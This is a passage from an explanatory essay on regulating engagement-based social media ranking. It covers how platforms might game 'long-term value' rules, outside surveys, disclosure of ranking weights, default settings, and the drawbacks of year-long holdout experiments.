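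On this reasoning, a feed that ranks posts only by clicks has the weakest claim to protection. A platform strengthens its claim when it starts to favor accurate or civil posts, even though lawmakers may want that change. Moehring and colleagues try to avoid the problem by letting each platform define long-term value. They acknowledge that courts might still reject laws based on their guidance.

### Gaming the rules

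Letting companies define long-term value also makes the rules easier to evade. A company could choose daily use, which the Knight-Georgetown Institute lists as a possible measure, and use driven by habit or social traps would then count as value. But the institute says predictions of long-term value need support from what users explicitly say they want. Unless a law included that condition, platforms could relabel retention as long-term value and keep ranking by it.

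Surveys by outsiders offer a check that companies can't easily manipulate. Regulators in Britain and Australia already ask the public about their experiences online, which requires no data from platforms. Asking people whether they wish a platform had never existed can also reveal a social trap, in which people use a platform because others do, even though they would prefer a world without it. A 2024 Harris Poll reportedly found that almost half of Generation Z users wished TikTok, X and Snapchat had never existed, while far fewer felt that way about YouTube or Netflix.

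Creators could exploit published weights too. After X released its weights in August 2026, a marketing agency published them as a guide to getting more reach. *Better Feeds* would have platforms disclose only which quarter of the range each weight falls into, partly because companies may call the exact numbers trade secrets. This would tell creators less, but it could mislead everyone else. X's weight for a second of viewing is so small that it would fall in the lowest quarter, even though viewing can add more to a post's score than likes or replies do. To avoid this, platforms would need to report how much each reaction typically adds to scores. Systems that learn how to combine reactions, such as Kuaishou's, have no fixed weights to report.

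### Defaults and long experiments

Few people change their settings, so a better feed that adults have to choose may reach only a small share of them. The rule can even backfire if the alternative is poor, because people may try it and switch back, and the company can then say they prefer engagement ranking. Making long-term value the default would reach people who never change their settings, but it would also give platforms and regulators more power to decide what people see without asking them.

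The year-long experiments don't depend on users choosing anything. Publishing the results would embarrass a company whose changes had raised clicks but made people less satisfied. A company could cheat by neglecting the frozen version, for example by not retraining its models, so the auditor would have to inspect both versions.

Withholding changes can also be dangerous. Martin cites a Bloomberg report that TikTok denied about 10% of its users a safeguard against repeated exposure to harmful subjects. That group included a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. The report doesn't establish that the safeguard would have saved him. *Better Feeds* would let platforms give the frozen group changes meant specifically to prevent direct and immediate harm, provided those changes don't increase engagement or revenue. That condition seems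 too strict, because it would rule out a safety measure that also made people use the app more.

People in the frozen group would also still see posts written by everyone else, so the comparison would miss part of any effect that spreads between users. The experiment would compare this year's feed only with last year's, so it may find no difference if both keep people up past midnight.
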